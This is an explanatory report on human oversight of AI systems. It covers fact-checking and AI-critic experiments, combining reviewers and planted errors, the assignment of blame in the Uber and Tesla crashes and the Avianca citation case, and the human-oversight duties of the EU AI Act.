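Reviewers may do better if they see the sources an AI system found but not its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. Online workers judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and given a verdict. The researchers showed different groups of workers different parts of this output.

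The experiment focused on 280 sentences for which the AI had low confidence. The AI's verdicts on these were right only about 60% of the time.

| What the raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than without AI |
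| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than without AI |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Warnings in several places that the output could be misleading did not prevent the loss of accuracy when the AI was wrong.

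The quotations avoided this trade-off. They reduced the raters' error rate from about 29% to 21% in cases the AI had judged correctly. The raters also did slightly better in cases the AI had got wrong, but that increase could be due to chance. The benefit was therefore mostly comparable to a lower false override rate, rather than a higher correction rate. The comparison is inexact because these raters had not seen the AI's verdicts and so could not override them.

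Quotations, like the highlighted path in the maze, are useful because checking them takes a person less time than searching from scratch. They can also help when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. They would help less if the AI had missed the most important source. The experiment did not test sentences on which the AI was confident and wrong.

The advantage also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, individual accuracy without AI had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences. The quotations no longer improved the raters' accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and the AI's full output made them significantly less accurate. A company that tests a review tool only on new staff could therefore keep using it after it starts making them less accurate.

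### AI critics

Another approach is to give reviewers a second AI system that looks for mistakes in the first one's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version from OpenAI called CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 and trained to comment on problems in code written by ChatGPT. To create a test with known answers, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and recorded them.

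CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human contractors did. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers think contractors missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and sometimes because they didn't know the software libraries involved.

The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. The table compares reviews of code in which a person had found a real bug.

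| Reviewer | Serious problems covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More than a person | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | Between the other two |

People working with the critic found more problems than people alone but also made more false claims. They deleted many of the critic's comments and seldom added their own. They helped mainly by removing false claims, which gave a better balance between finding problems and avoiding false claims than the critic could achieve alone by writing shorter reviews.

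If a programmer rejects an invented bug, it only wastes time, but if they change working code because of it, the effect is the same as that of a false override. The study measured the quality of the reviews, not the quality of the code that developers would have produced after reading them.

False warnings become a bigger problem when real bugs are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pieces of code contain a serious bug, and a critic flags 80% of the buggy pieces and 20% of the sound ones. The reviewer receives 40 real warnings and 190 false ones, so only 17% of the warnings are real. After rejecting many false warnings, the reviewer may start to dismiss real ones.

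AI critics have since become a normal part of software development. At a company studied by He et al., AI tools reviewed most proposed code changes, but the data don't show how many real defects the tools found or whether they helped people find more. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, human testers added almost nothing to the automated check.

The fact-checking experiment tested more directly how such help affects a reviewer's judgement. When the AI was wrong, its reasoning and verdicts, which resemble a critic's comments, misled raters. A critic that points to a specific line and gives the programmer a quick way to test the claim would probably be safer than one that only argues that the code is faulty.

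### More than one reviewer

Adding a second person doesn't necessarily catch more errors if both people look at the same AI output together. In Skitka's flight simulator experiments, crews of two made about as many errors as people working alone. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share a task. Another is that both crew members trusted the same prompt.

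Combining the answers of several reviewers who work separately can improve accuracy. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, taking the most common answer from several unassisted raters raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% across all the sentences. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, raters who saw the AI's quotations were right 75.1% of the time individually and 84.5% of the time when their answers were combined.

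The researchers then used the AI's answers for the sentences on which it was confident and these combined human answers for the rest. Accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This synergy contrasts with the studies described earlier in which choosing between human and AI answers by confidence recovered almost nothing. One possible reason is that Jain and colleagues measured confidence by running the AI 50 times and counting how often it gave the same answer, which was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. They chose the confidence threshold after seeing the results, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

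The rule for combining reviewers' answers determines what the group can achieve. Suppose three people separately review 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time. Each person corrects 40% of the wrong answers and changes 5% of the right ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Wrong answers corrected (of 100) | Right answers spoiled (of 900) |
|---|---:|---:|
| One person decides | 40 | 45 |
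| Any of the three can change the answer | 78 | 128 |
| At least two must agree on the change | 35 | 7 |

Letting any reviewer change the answer catches the most mistakes but greatly increases total errors. Requiring two reviewers to agree reduces total errors from 100 without review to about 70, but catches fewer of the AI's mistakes than one reviewer would. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most reviewers miss. When a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, it is better to let any reviewer send the case for a closer look.

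Real reviewers would gain less than this example suggests, because they often miss the same things. In OpenAI's study, a second contractor gave a much lower rating to only 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless. The figure was 24% when CriticGPT had reported a problem and the second contractor could read its comment. McAleese and colleagues selected those answers because CriticGPT had reported a problem, so the two figures don't show how much it helped.

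### Responsibility and planted errors

People may check more carefully if they are accountable for the result, but the effect depends on what they are accountable for. In the flight simulator experiment, students who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility made more errors. This is a correlation, and careless students may have been more likely to see checking as the computer's job.

Responsibility can also make people accept wrong advice, as with the two radiologists in the aneurysm study who feared legal consequences if they ignored a mark. A reviewer has a reason to flag everything if blamed only for missed errors, and to approve work if a manager counts how much gets finished. An employer who wants accurate reviews would have to measure both missed errors and false alarms.

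An organisation can measure how well reviewers detect errors by planting some wrong answers in the work, along with answers it knows to be right, and counting how many of each the reviewers change. The greenhouse gas experiment used planted errors to measure detection, as did OpenAI with inserted bugs and Anthropic with dangerous commands. Beck and colleagues suggest placing planted errors throughout a task to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

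It takes time to test a reviewer on enough planted errors to get a useful estimate of their correction rate. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, their true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. Planted errors may also differ from real ones. In OpenAI's study, the inserted bugs were more serious and harder to find than the natural bugs, partly because contractors had already caught all of the natural ones.

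Planting errors to test reviewers could change how they review. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and a manager adds five errors to every 100 answers, almost 6% of the answers will be wrong. Reviewers might then reject more correct answers, much as radiologists flagged more healthy women when cancer was common. Someone also has to remove every planted error before the work is used.

It is less clear whether planted errors keep people attentive. In the greenhouse gas experiment, early mistakes did not change how participants reviewed later figures, but nobody told them which answers had been wrong. Showing reviewers the planted errors they missed would also give them feedback, which looked promising in the coding experiment and the meta-analysis described earlier.

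### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Effect | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not requiring a typed correction | More wrong answers caught, but more right ones rejected | Other people have to make the corrections | One large randomised experiment with online workers |
| Choosing reviewers who are sceptical of AI | More wrong answers caught, but more right ones rejected | A survey and a smaller choice of reviewers | Correlation in one experiment |
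| Bonuses for accuracy | Fewer wrong answers accepted on mazes, no clear effect on emissions data or X-rays | The payments | Mixed results from three experiments |
| Warnings | Fewer wrong answers accepted in two of three experiments, with no visible rise in false overrides | Almost none | Mixed results on one simple task |
| Explanations that are easy to check | Fewer wrong answers accepted when the task is hard | Designing explanations that expose mistakes | Several experiments on an artificial task |
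| Evidence without a verdict | Fewer errors when the AI is right and no clear change when it is wrong; no benefit for practised raters | Time to read the sources | One study of sentences on which the AI was unsure |
| An AI critic | More real bugs found, but more invented ones | Time spent rejecting false claims | One company's study from 2024, without a measure of the final code |
| Several separate reviewers with a majority vote | Higher overall accuracy, but possibly fewer AI mistakes caught if most people miss them | Several times as much human work | Consistent gains within one study |
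| Making reviewers answer for accuracy | Possibly more careful checking, but also defensive decisions | Measuring both missed errors and false overrides | Indirect evidence from a correlation and interviews |
| Planted errors | A measure of both rates; the effect on attention is uncertain | Preparing the errors and removing them afterwards | Useful for measurement, but little evidence that they improve reviewing |

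## Who is blamed and who is liable when a joint decision goes wrong?

When a person and a machine fail together, the person closest to the failure often takes most of the blame, even if others had more control over its causes. After an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, only its operator faced criminal charges. Courts can spread responsibility more widely. In 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a crash that occurred while the driver was looking for his phone. The prospect of blame can also affect decisions, because a professional may find it safer to agree with an AI system than to overrule it.

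### Cause, blame, duty and liability

People often use the word "responsible" for four different things. The table separates them, using a cancer that a screening clinic missed.

| Kind of responsibility | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Whether the outcome would have been different if someone had acted differently | The software left the tumour unmarked, the radiologist overlooked it, and the clinic had stopped using a second reader |
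| Moral blame | Whether someone acted wrongly, given what they knew and could do | A radiologist who never opened the images deserves more blame than one who studied them carefully |
| Professional duty | What a job requires of the person who does it | A radiologist who signs a report has to look at the images |
| Legal liability | Who has to pay compensation or face punishment | The clinic may have to pay for its employee's negligence |

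Investigators can establish what caused an accident without deciding who is to blame or who is liable. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, names a probable cause for each accident it investigates but does not assign fault. US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, according to the agency's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

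Causal contributions don't have to add up to 100%. If either a second reader or better software would have caught the tumour, then the loss of the reader and the fault in the software were each necessary for the mistake. When a jury says that one party was 33% responsible, the percentage is a judgement about fault rather than a measurement.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is held responsible for what it does. But a learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned, so its manufacturer and operator can't predict it, even in principle. Matthias argues that they can't fairly be held responsible for it. Society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional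 ideas of responsibility can't close.

Suppose screening software keeps learning from new mammograms and gradually becomes worse at spotting a rare kind of tumour. Its developers could not have predicted the change, and the clinic has tested the software properly. If the software clears a woman's mammogram automatically, no radiologist has made a decision about her.

One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict which mistake will follow. A developer may not know which cancers the software will miss, but does know that it will miss some. The developer can decide how closely to monitor the software, and the clinic chooses how many mammograms to clear without a human reader. The developer and the clinic can share responsibility for those choices.

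However, responsibility can be shared among so many people that each person's share is too small to matter. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. If 50 people each made a small and reasonable contribution to a system, a patient harmed by it may find that none of them did anything clearly wrong.

A legislature or a contract can decide in advance who will answer for the outcome. A clinic could agree to compensate every patient harmed by an automatic all-clear, whoever was at fault. This solves the problem of compensation, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. Such an arrangement can also be unfair if the person who has to answer for the system can't influence it.

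Consent makes such an arrangement fairer. Someone who accepts a job as a supervisor, knowing what it involves, has a duty that a bystander doesn't. But people can't meaningfully agree to catch failures they have no realistic chance of noticing. An employer who promises them time to check and then doubles their workload can't rely on the original agreement.

These replies weaken the claim that the gap is unavoidable. The hardest cases are those in which everyone took reasonable precautions and the machine still failed in a way nobody expected. Even then, someone can have a duty to explain the failure and prevent it from happening again.

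### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worries that nobody will be responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of an important water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

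Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the designers had given them misleading information, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated problems with the filter that clogged and set off the accident. The managers and designers had made their decisions long before the emergency, so they were less visible in the early news coverage.

After the crash of Air France flight 447, American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that ice could block the speed sensors on this type of aircraft and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. Official rules can also concentrate blame on the pilot. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong,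 only the pilot can officially have failed.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a computerised radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could learn of the overdoses only from patients who reported pain.

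A moral crumple zone therefore seems most likely when an accident attracts immediate publicity and the operator appears to have had a chance to prevent it. The evidence is a few famous accidents and the American news coverage of them, so it can't show how often this happens. Elish writes about public blame but not legal liability. Calling blame misplaced also requires judging how much control the person had, which people can dispute. The Air France pilots, for example, could still have recovered from the stall for some time after it began.

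The two theories can apply to the same accident. When it is hard to say who is responsible, people may blame whoever was nearest.

### What happened in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had installed its own experimental driving system in the car, a Volvo SUV. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

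| Seconds before impact | What the system did | What the operator did |
|---:|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Kept looking down |
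| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off when the operator took over | Began to steer away |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

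The system detected the woman early enough but never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators regularly encountered this and the company's training covered it.

The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber wanted to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms and relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. But the system gave no alert when the delay began. If it could not avoid a crash within its braking limit, it would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

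Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with the built-in braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent test with a crash dummy also found that the standard car avoided the collision or slowed down significantly. Uber fixed both problems after the crash.

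The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond.

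Uber had made this kind of inattention more dangerous. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found that 18 operators had broken the ban on phones. Nine were retrained and nine were dismissed. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. The company had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing.

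The operator had already completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and vigilance is likely to decline under those conditions. The table shows what the NTSB concluded and what happened to each party.

| Party | NTSB's finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Probable cause: she failed to watch the road because of her phone | Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020; she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation |
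| Uber | Contributing factors: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and too little protection against inattention | Arizona suspended its testing; prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge it |
| Arizona's transport department | Contributing factor: insufficient oversight of testing | The NTSB recommended that the state require applications for tests |
| Pedestrian | Contributing factor: she crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement | She died |

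The operator is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. Elish discussed the case before the final report, when it was still unclear whether the operator had been looking at her phone or the car's touchscreen. The final evidence shows that she had a real chance to prevent the crash and broke a rule she knew. She had also trained for the job and agreed to do it.

Her consent did not remove Uber's duties. She could control only the last few seconds, while the company had months to restore the second operator, review the recordings or make the Volvo's brakes work alongside its system. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber could have expected some operators to behave this way. Yet within days of the crash, a newspaper quoted Tempe's police chief as saying that Uber would probably not be at fault.

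There was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes either. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of wrong classifications, but investigators traced the failure to specific decisions by Uber. The difficulty was that many people had contributed to the failure, and the criminal case dealt with only one of them.

### How a Florida jury divided the fault

A civil court can divide responsibility, which a criminal prosecution of one person can't do. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he drove through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit an SUV parked beside the road and the couple standing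 next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and the driver responsible for the rest. Punitive damages made Tesla's share of the damages much larger than that percentage suggests. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which is more than 80% of the total.

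McGee had already settled with the injured man and the dead woman's family, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. It argued that it should not be held responsible for a distracted driver's actions. The jury decided that the way Tesla had designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make the driver inattentive.

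The disagreement is about whether a driver's misuse ends the manufacturer's responsibility. McGee knew that he had to watch the road, and the software did not make him reach for his phone. But a manufacturer can expect some drivers to pay less attention when the car steers itself, much as Uber could expect its operators to. If a different design would have kept more drivers attentive, the manufacturer had some control over the crash.

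The same month, Tesla's lawyers asked the judge to throw out the verdict. She refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence more than supported the verdict. Tesla then appealed, and several outside groups took its side in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that the law should not require car makers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means three times $42.6 million, Tesla would owe about $170 million instead of $243 million.

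The appeal was still pending in August 2026, so the verdict may not stand, and it comes from one jury and one set of facts. Still, the verdict shows that jurors can blame a driver for most of a crash and also hold the manufacturer liable for making the driver's mistake more likely.

Comparing the two crashes doesn't show how much the legal process itself mattered, because Uber was testing an experimental car with a paid operator, whereas Tesla had sold its car to a customer. In both crashes, though, a person stopped watching a car that needed human supervision. After the Tempe crash, a criminal court dealt with the operator, while the Florida jury could also consider the company.

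### Who answers for an AI agent at work?

Many companies have yet to decide who is responsible for their AI systems' mistakes. Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer for a serious AI mistake. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter named the employee who used the tool, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. About 10% blamed the company that sold the AI, and about 10% were unsure.

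The survey measures opinions about a general question, so managers might agree more if they had the details of a particular case. But the disagreement is itself a problem, because if an employee expects the risk team to catch mistakes and the risk team expects the employee to, nobody may check.

Entrepreneur also describes a case at a large US retailer, where an employee used AI to automate emails to customers. A mistake in the instructions led the AI to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in less than six hours. The example comes from a vice president at a company that sells employee-monitoring software and has an interest in publicising such cases.

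The employee made the mistake in the instructions but may not be responsible for all the damage. Someone also let the system email thousands of customers without a limit or a trial run. A manager who could have required either one had more control over the scale of the accident than the employee did.

Some companies assign responsibility by requiring a particular person's approval. The Straits Times reports that Amazon has said junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes to software. This makes it clear who will answer for a bad change, but it doesn't ensure that the senior engineer has time to find the mistake. As the volume of code grew at the software company described earlier, reviewers approved about twice as many changes without comment as before.

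### Why lawyers answer for invented citations

Courts apply a much simpler rule to lawyers who use AI. Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules for civil cases, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and standing by them after the court questioned them.

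The rule leaves no responsibility gap, because the signatory has to answer for the document whatever tool produced it. It is also usually fair, because a lawyer can look up each cited case in a legal database within minutes, has full authority to remove the citation, and can delay signing until the check is complete.

The same rule would be much harsher on a reviewer without that control. A radiologist who has to approve hundreds of drafted reports in a shift may not have time to examine each image properly. The signature would still identify someone to blame, but it would be poor evidence that the person could have prevented the mistake. An employer who wants it to be better evidence has to give reviewers enough time to check the work and allow them to refuse it.

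### How the configuration shifts the blame

How the work is arranged affects who appears to have made the decision. The table applies the reasoning from these cases to a breast screening clinic. It shows where blame is likely to fall, which may differ from where it should fall or where a court would place liability.

| Configuration | Who is likely to take the blame for a missed cancer | Why |
|---|---|---|
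| AI-advised decision | The radiologist | The radiologist made the final choice, and a record may show that the AI advised otherwise |
| AI draft with human review | The radiologist who signed | The signature implies a full check, even if there was little time for one |
| Independent double reading | The arbitrator, if one reader flagged the cancer; otherwise both readers or the clinic | A disagreement puts a warning on record |
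| Triage | The clinic or the developer, if no radiologist saw the mammogram | Nobody made a decision about that patient |
| Deferral | The radiologist for deferred cases, the clinic or the developer for the rest | The system records who handled each case |
| Supervision | The supervisor | The duty to step in appears to cover every failure, including those the supervisor could not notice |
| AI alone | The clinic or the developer | No individual was close to the decision |

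Keeping a person close to every decision provides someone to blame for mistakes, when attention might otherwise turn to the organisation. This gives the organisation a questionable reason to keep a human reviewer. Elish calls an operator who absorbs responsibility in this way a "liability sponge". A clinic, for example, might prefer to have a radiologist sign every result even if an arrangement with less human involvement made fewer mistakes.

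Recorded disagreements can also look much worse in hindsight than they did at the time. In the British screening study described earlier, arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who turned out to have cancer, but in many of these cases the AI had marked the wrong place. Someone who saw only the AI's warning and the later diagnosis might conclude that the arbitrators had ignored good advice every time.

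### Do professionals have a reason to defer?

A professional who expects more blame for overruling the AI than for agreeing with it has a reason to defer, even when the evidence suggests the AI is wrong. Suppose, for example, that a radiologist thinks a missed cancer is *M* times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. If *p* is the chance that the woman has cancer, recalling her is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is above 1/(1 + *M*).

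The table is based on invented numbers and the assumption that a missed cancer feels twice as bad to the radiologist if the AI had flagged it, and half as bad if the AI had missed it too.

| What the record shows | Cost of a missed cancer, compared with an unneeded recall | The radiologist recalls the woman if the chance of cancer is above |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI was used | 49 | 2.0% |
| The AI flagged the mammogram | 98 | 1.0% |
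| The AI did not flag it | 24.5 | 3.9% |

The percentages are the radiologist's estimates after taking the AI's answer into account, so the differences between the rows come entirely from the fear of blame. If the AI flags a mammogram and the radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 1.5%, the radiologist recalls the woman to avoid blame. If the AI does not flag it and the radiologist puts the chance at 3%, the radiologist sends an all-clear, although a recall would be better for the patient. Fear of blame therefore pushes the radiologist towards the AI's answer in both cases, which makes the two more likely to make the same mistake.

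Two radiologists in the aneurysm study feared legal consequences, which is some evidence of pressure to follow the AI's flags, but two interviews aren't enough to establish how common that pressure is or how large its effect would be. The opposite pressure, to relax when the AI finds nothing, depends on whether professionals believe that sharing a mistake with the AI will protect them.

A professional can also have reasons to resist the AI. For example, a radiologist who accepts a false mark may have to explain an unnecessary biopsy. A clinic could reduce the pressure to defer by asking radiologists to note briefly why they rejected a mark and judging them on whether that reason was sound when they gave it.

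## Does requiring a human in the decision keep control with people?

A rule that requires a human in the decision doesn't by itself keep control with people. It ensures that someone is present, but they may lack the time, information or authority to change a wrong result. The European Union's AI Act goes further than most older rules because it lists what the person must be able to do, but those duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. People can sometimes effectively check a faulty system, but finding out whether they do in a particular office requires measurement.

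### What the law requires

Most rules on human oversight give little detail about what the person should do. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

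The best-known restriction on solely automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). With several exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Suppose a benefits office uses software to score claims for possible fraud. If the software stops payments by itself, the decision is solely automated. If an official has to approve each stoppage, the office can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, even if the official approves every one.

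Data protection authorities have tried to close this gap. European guidance requires human oversight of a decision to be more than a token gesture, and British guidance adds that a decision a human merely rubber-stamps still falls under Article 22. Many such laws also let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision. As Green points out, this helps only those who know about the right and have the means to use it. The benefits office may also have stopped the payment long before anyone reviews the case.

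The AI Act has more detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include safety components of certain regulated products, and AI used in sensitive areas such as employment, education, policing and access to essential services. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

The company that develops the system (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

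| What the overseer must be able to do | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems | The official knows that the software often misreads irregular incomes |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The official knows that people can accept a high fraud score too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | The official knows that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of fraud |
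| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The official can keep paying a claimant who has a high score |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | The official can halt the scoring if it suddenly flags half of all claims |

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend the system if it has reason to think using it may present certain serious risks.

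Together, these duties cover most of what a person needs for control, except time. Neither the list in Article 14 nor the deployer's duty to choose and support overseers specifies how long a person should have for each case. A regulator could read "necessary support" to include enough time, but an employer could read it more narrowly.

### Two people to check a face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

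A second person can help a great deal if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each checker accepts 40% of false matches, and a match counts only if both accept it. If their mistakes are independent, only 16% of false matches get past both. If the same faces fool both people, the share could be as high as 40%, no better than with one checker. Requiring both to accept a match also means rejecting more true ones. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, two independent checkers will together reject almost 10%, which is reasonable if a false match could lead to an arrest.

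The two checkers are unlikely to be fully independent, because both start from a match the software has proposed. Each can also leave the work to the other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to a hiring system, they found that naming two overseers created a risk that neither would feel fully responsible.

The rule also doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom or their right to stay in a country.

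### When the duties start

The EU postponed these requirements shortly before many of them were due to take effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the original date for systems in sensitive areas such as employment and policing was 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for regulated products and their safety components from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready as the reasons for the delay.

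If a system reaches the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool released in November 2027 indefinitely without meeting them, as long as its design stayed much the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now only have to support its development. The separate duty to choose trained overseers for high-risk systems remains, but starts on the new dates.

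### Is it enough to know about automation bias?

Article 14 mentions automation bias, the only psychological bias in the AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. Overseers are probably prone to other biases too. Under-reliance, for example, can also lead to wrong decisions, but the Act doesn't mention it.

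Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the way the deployer organises the work also contributes to that bias. A software company could put a clear warning on every screen and train every official, but the warning would do little to help officials check the scores if the benefits office gave each of them 200 claims a day.

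Awareness is also a modest goal, because people in several of the experiments described earlier knew that the machine could be wrong and still followed much of its wrong advice. The Act requires providers to enable awareness, but Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether it should instead regulate the risk of automation bias directly.

That would be hard to enforce. To show that an official gave a fraud score too much weight, an inspector would need to know whether the claim was fraudulent, which the office may never learn, and what the official would have decided without the score, which nobody can observe. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias, so that providers don't have to work out for themselves what the duty means.

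### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that people can't reliably oversee algorithms, and that requiring them to do so makes flawed systems look acceptable. When such a system causes harm, the requirement lets vendors and agencies shift accountability to front-line staff. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score.

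The claim that people can't do the task rests largely on problems described in earlier sections, such as automation bias and under-reliance. Green adds examples from policing. Officers in London believed that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong.

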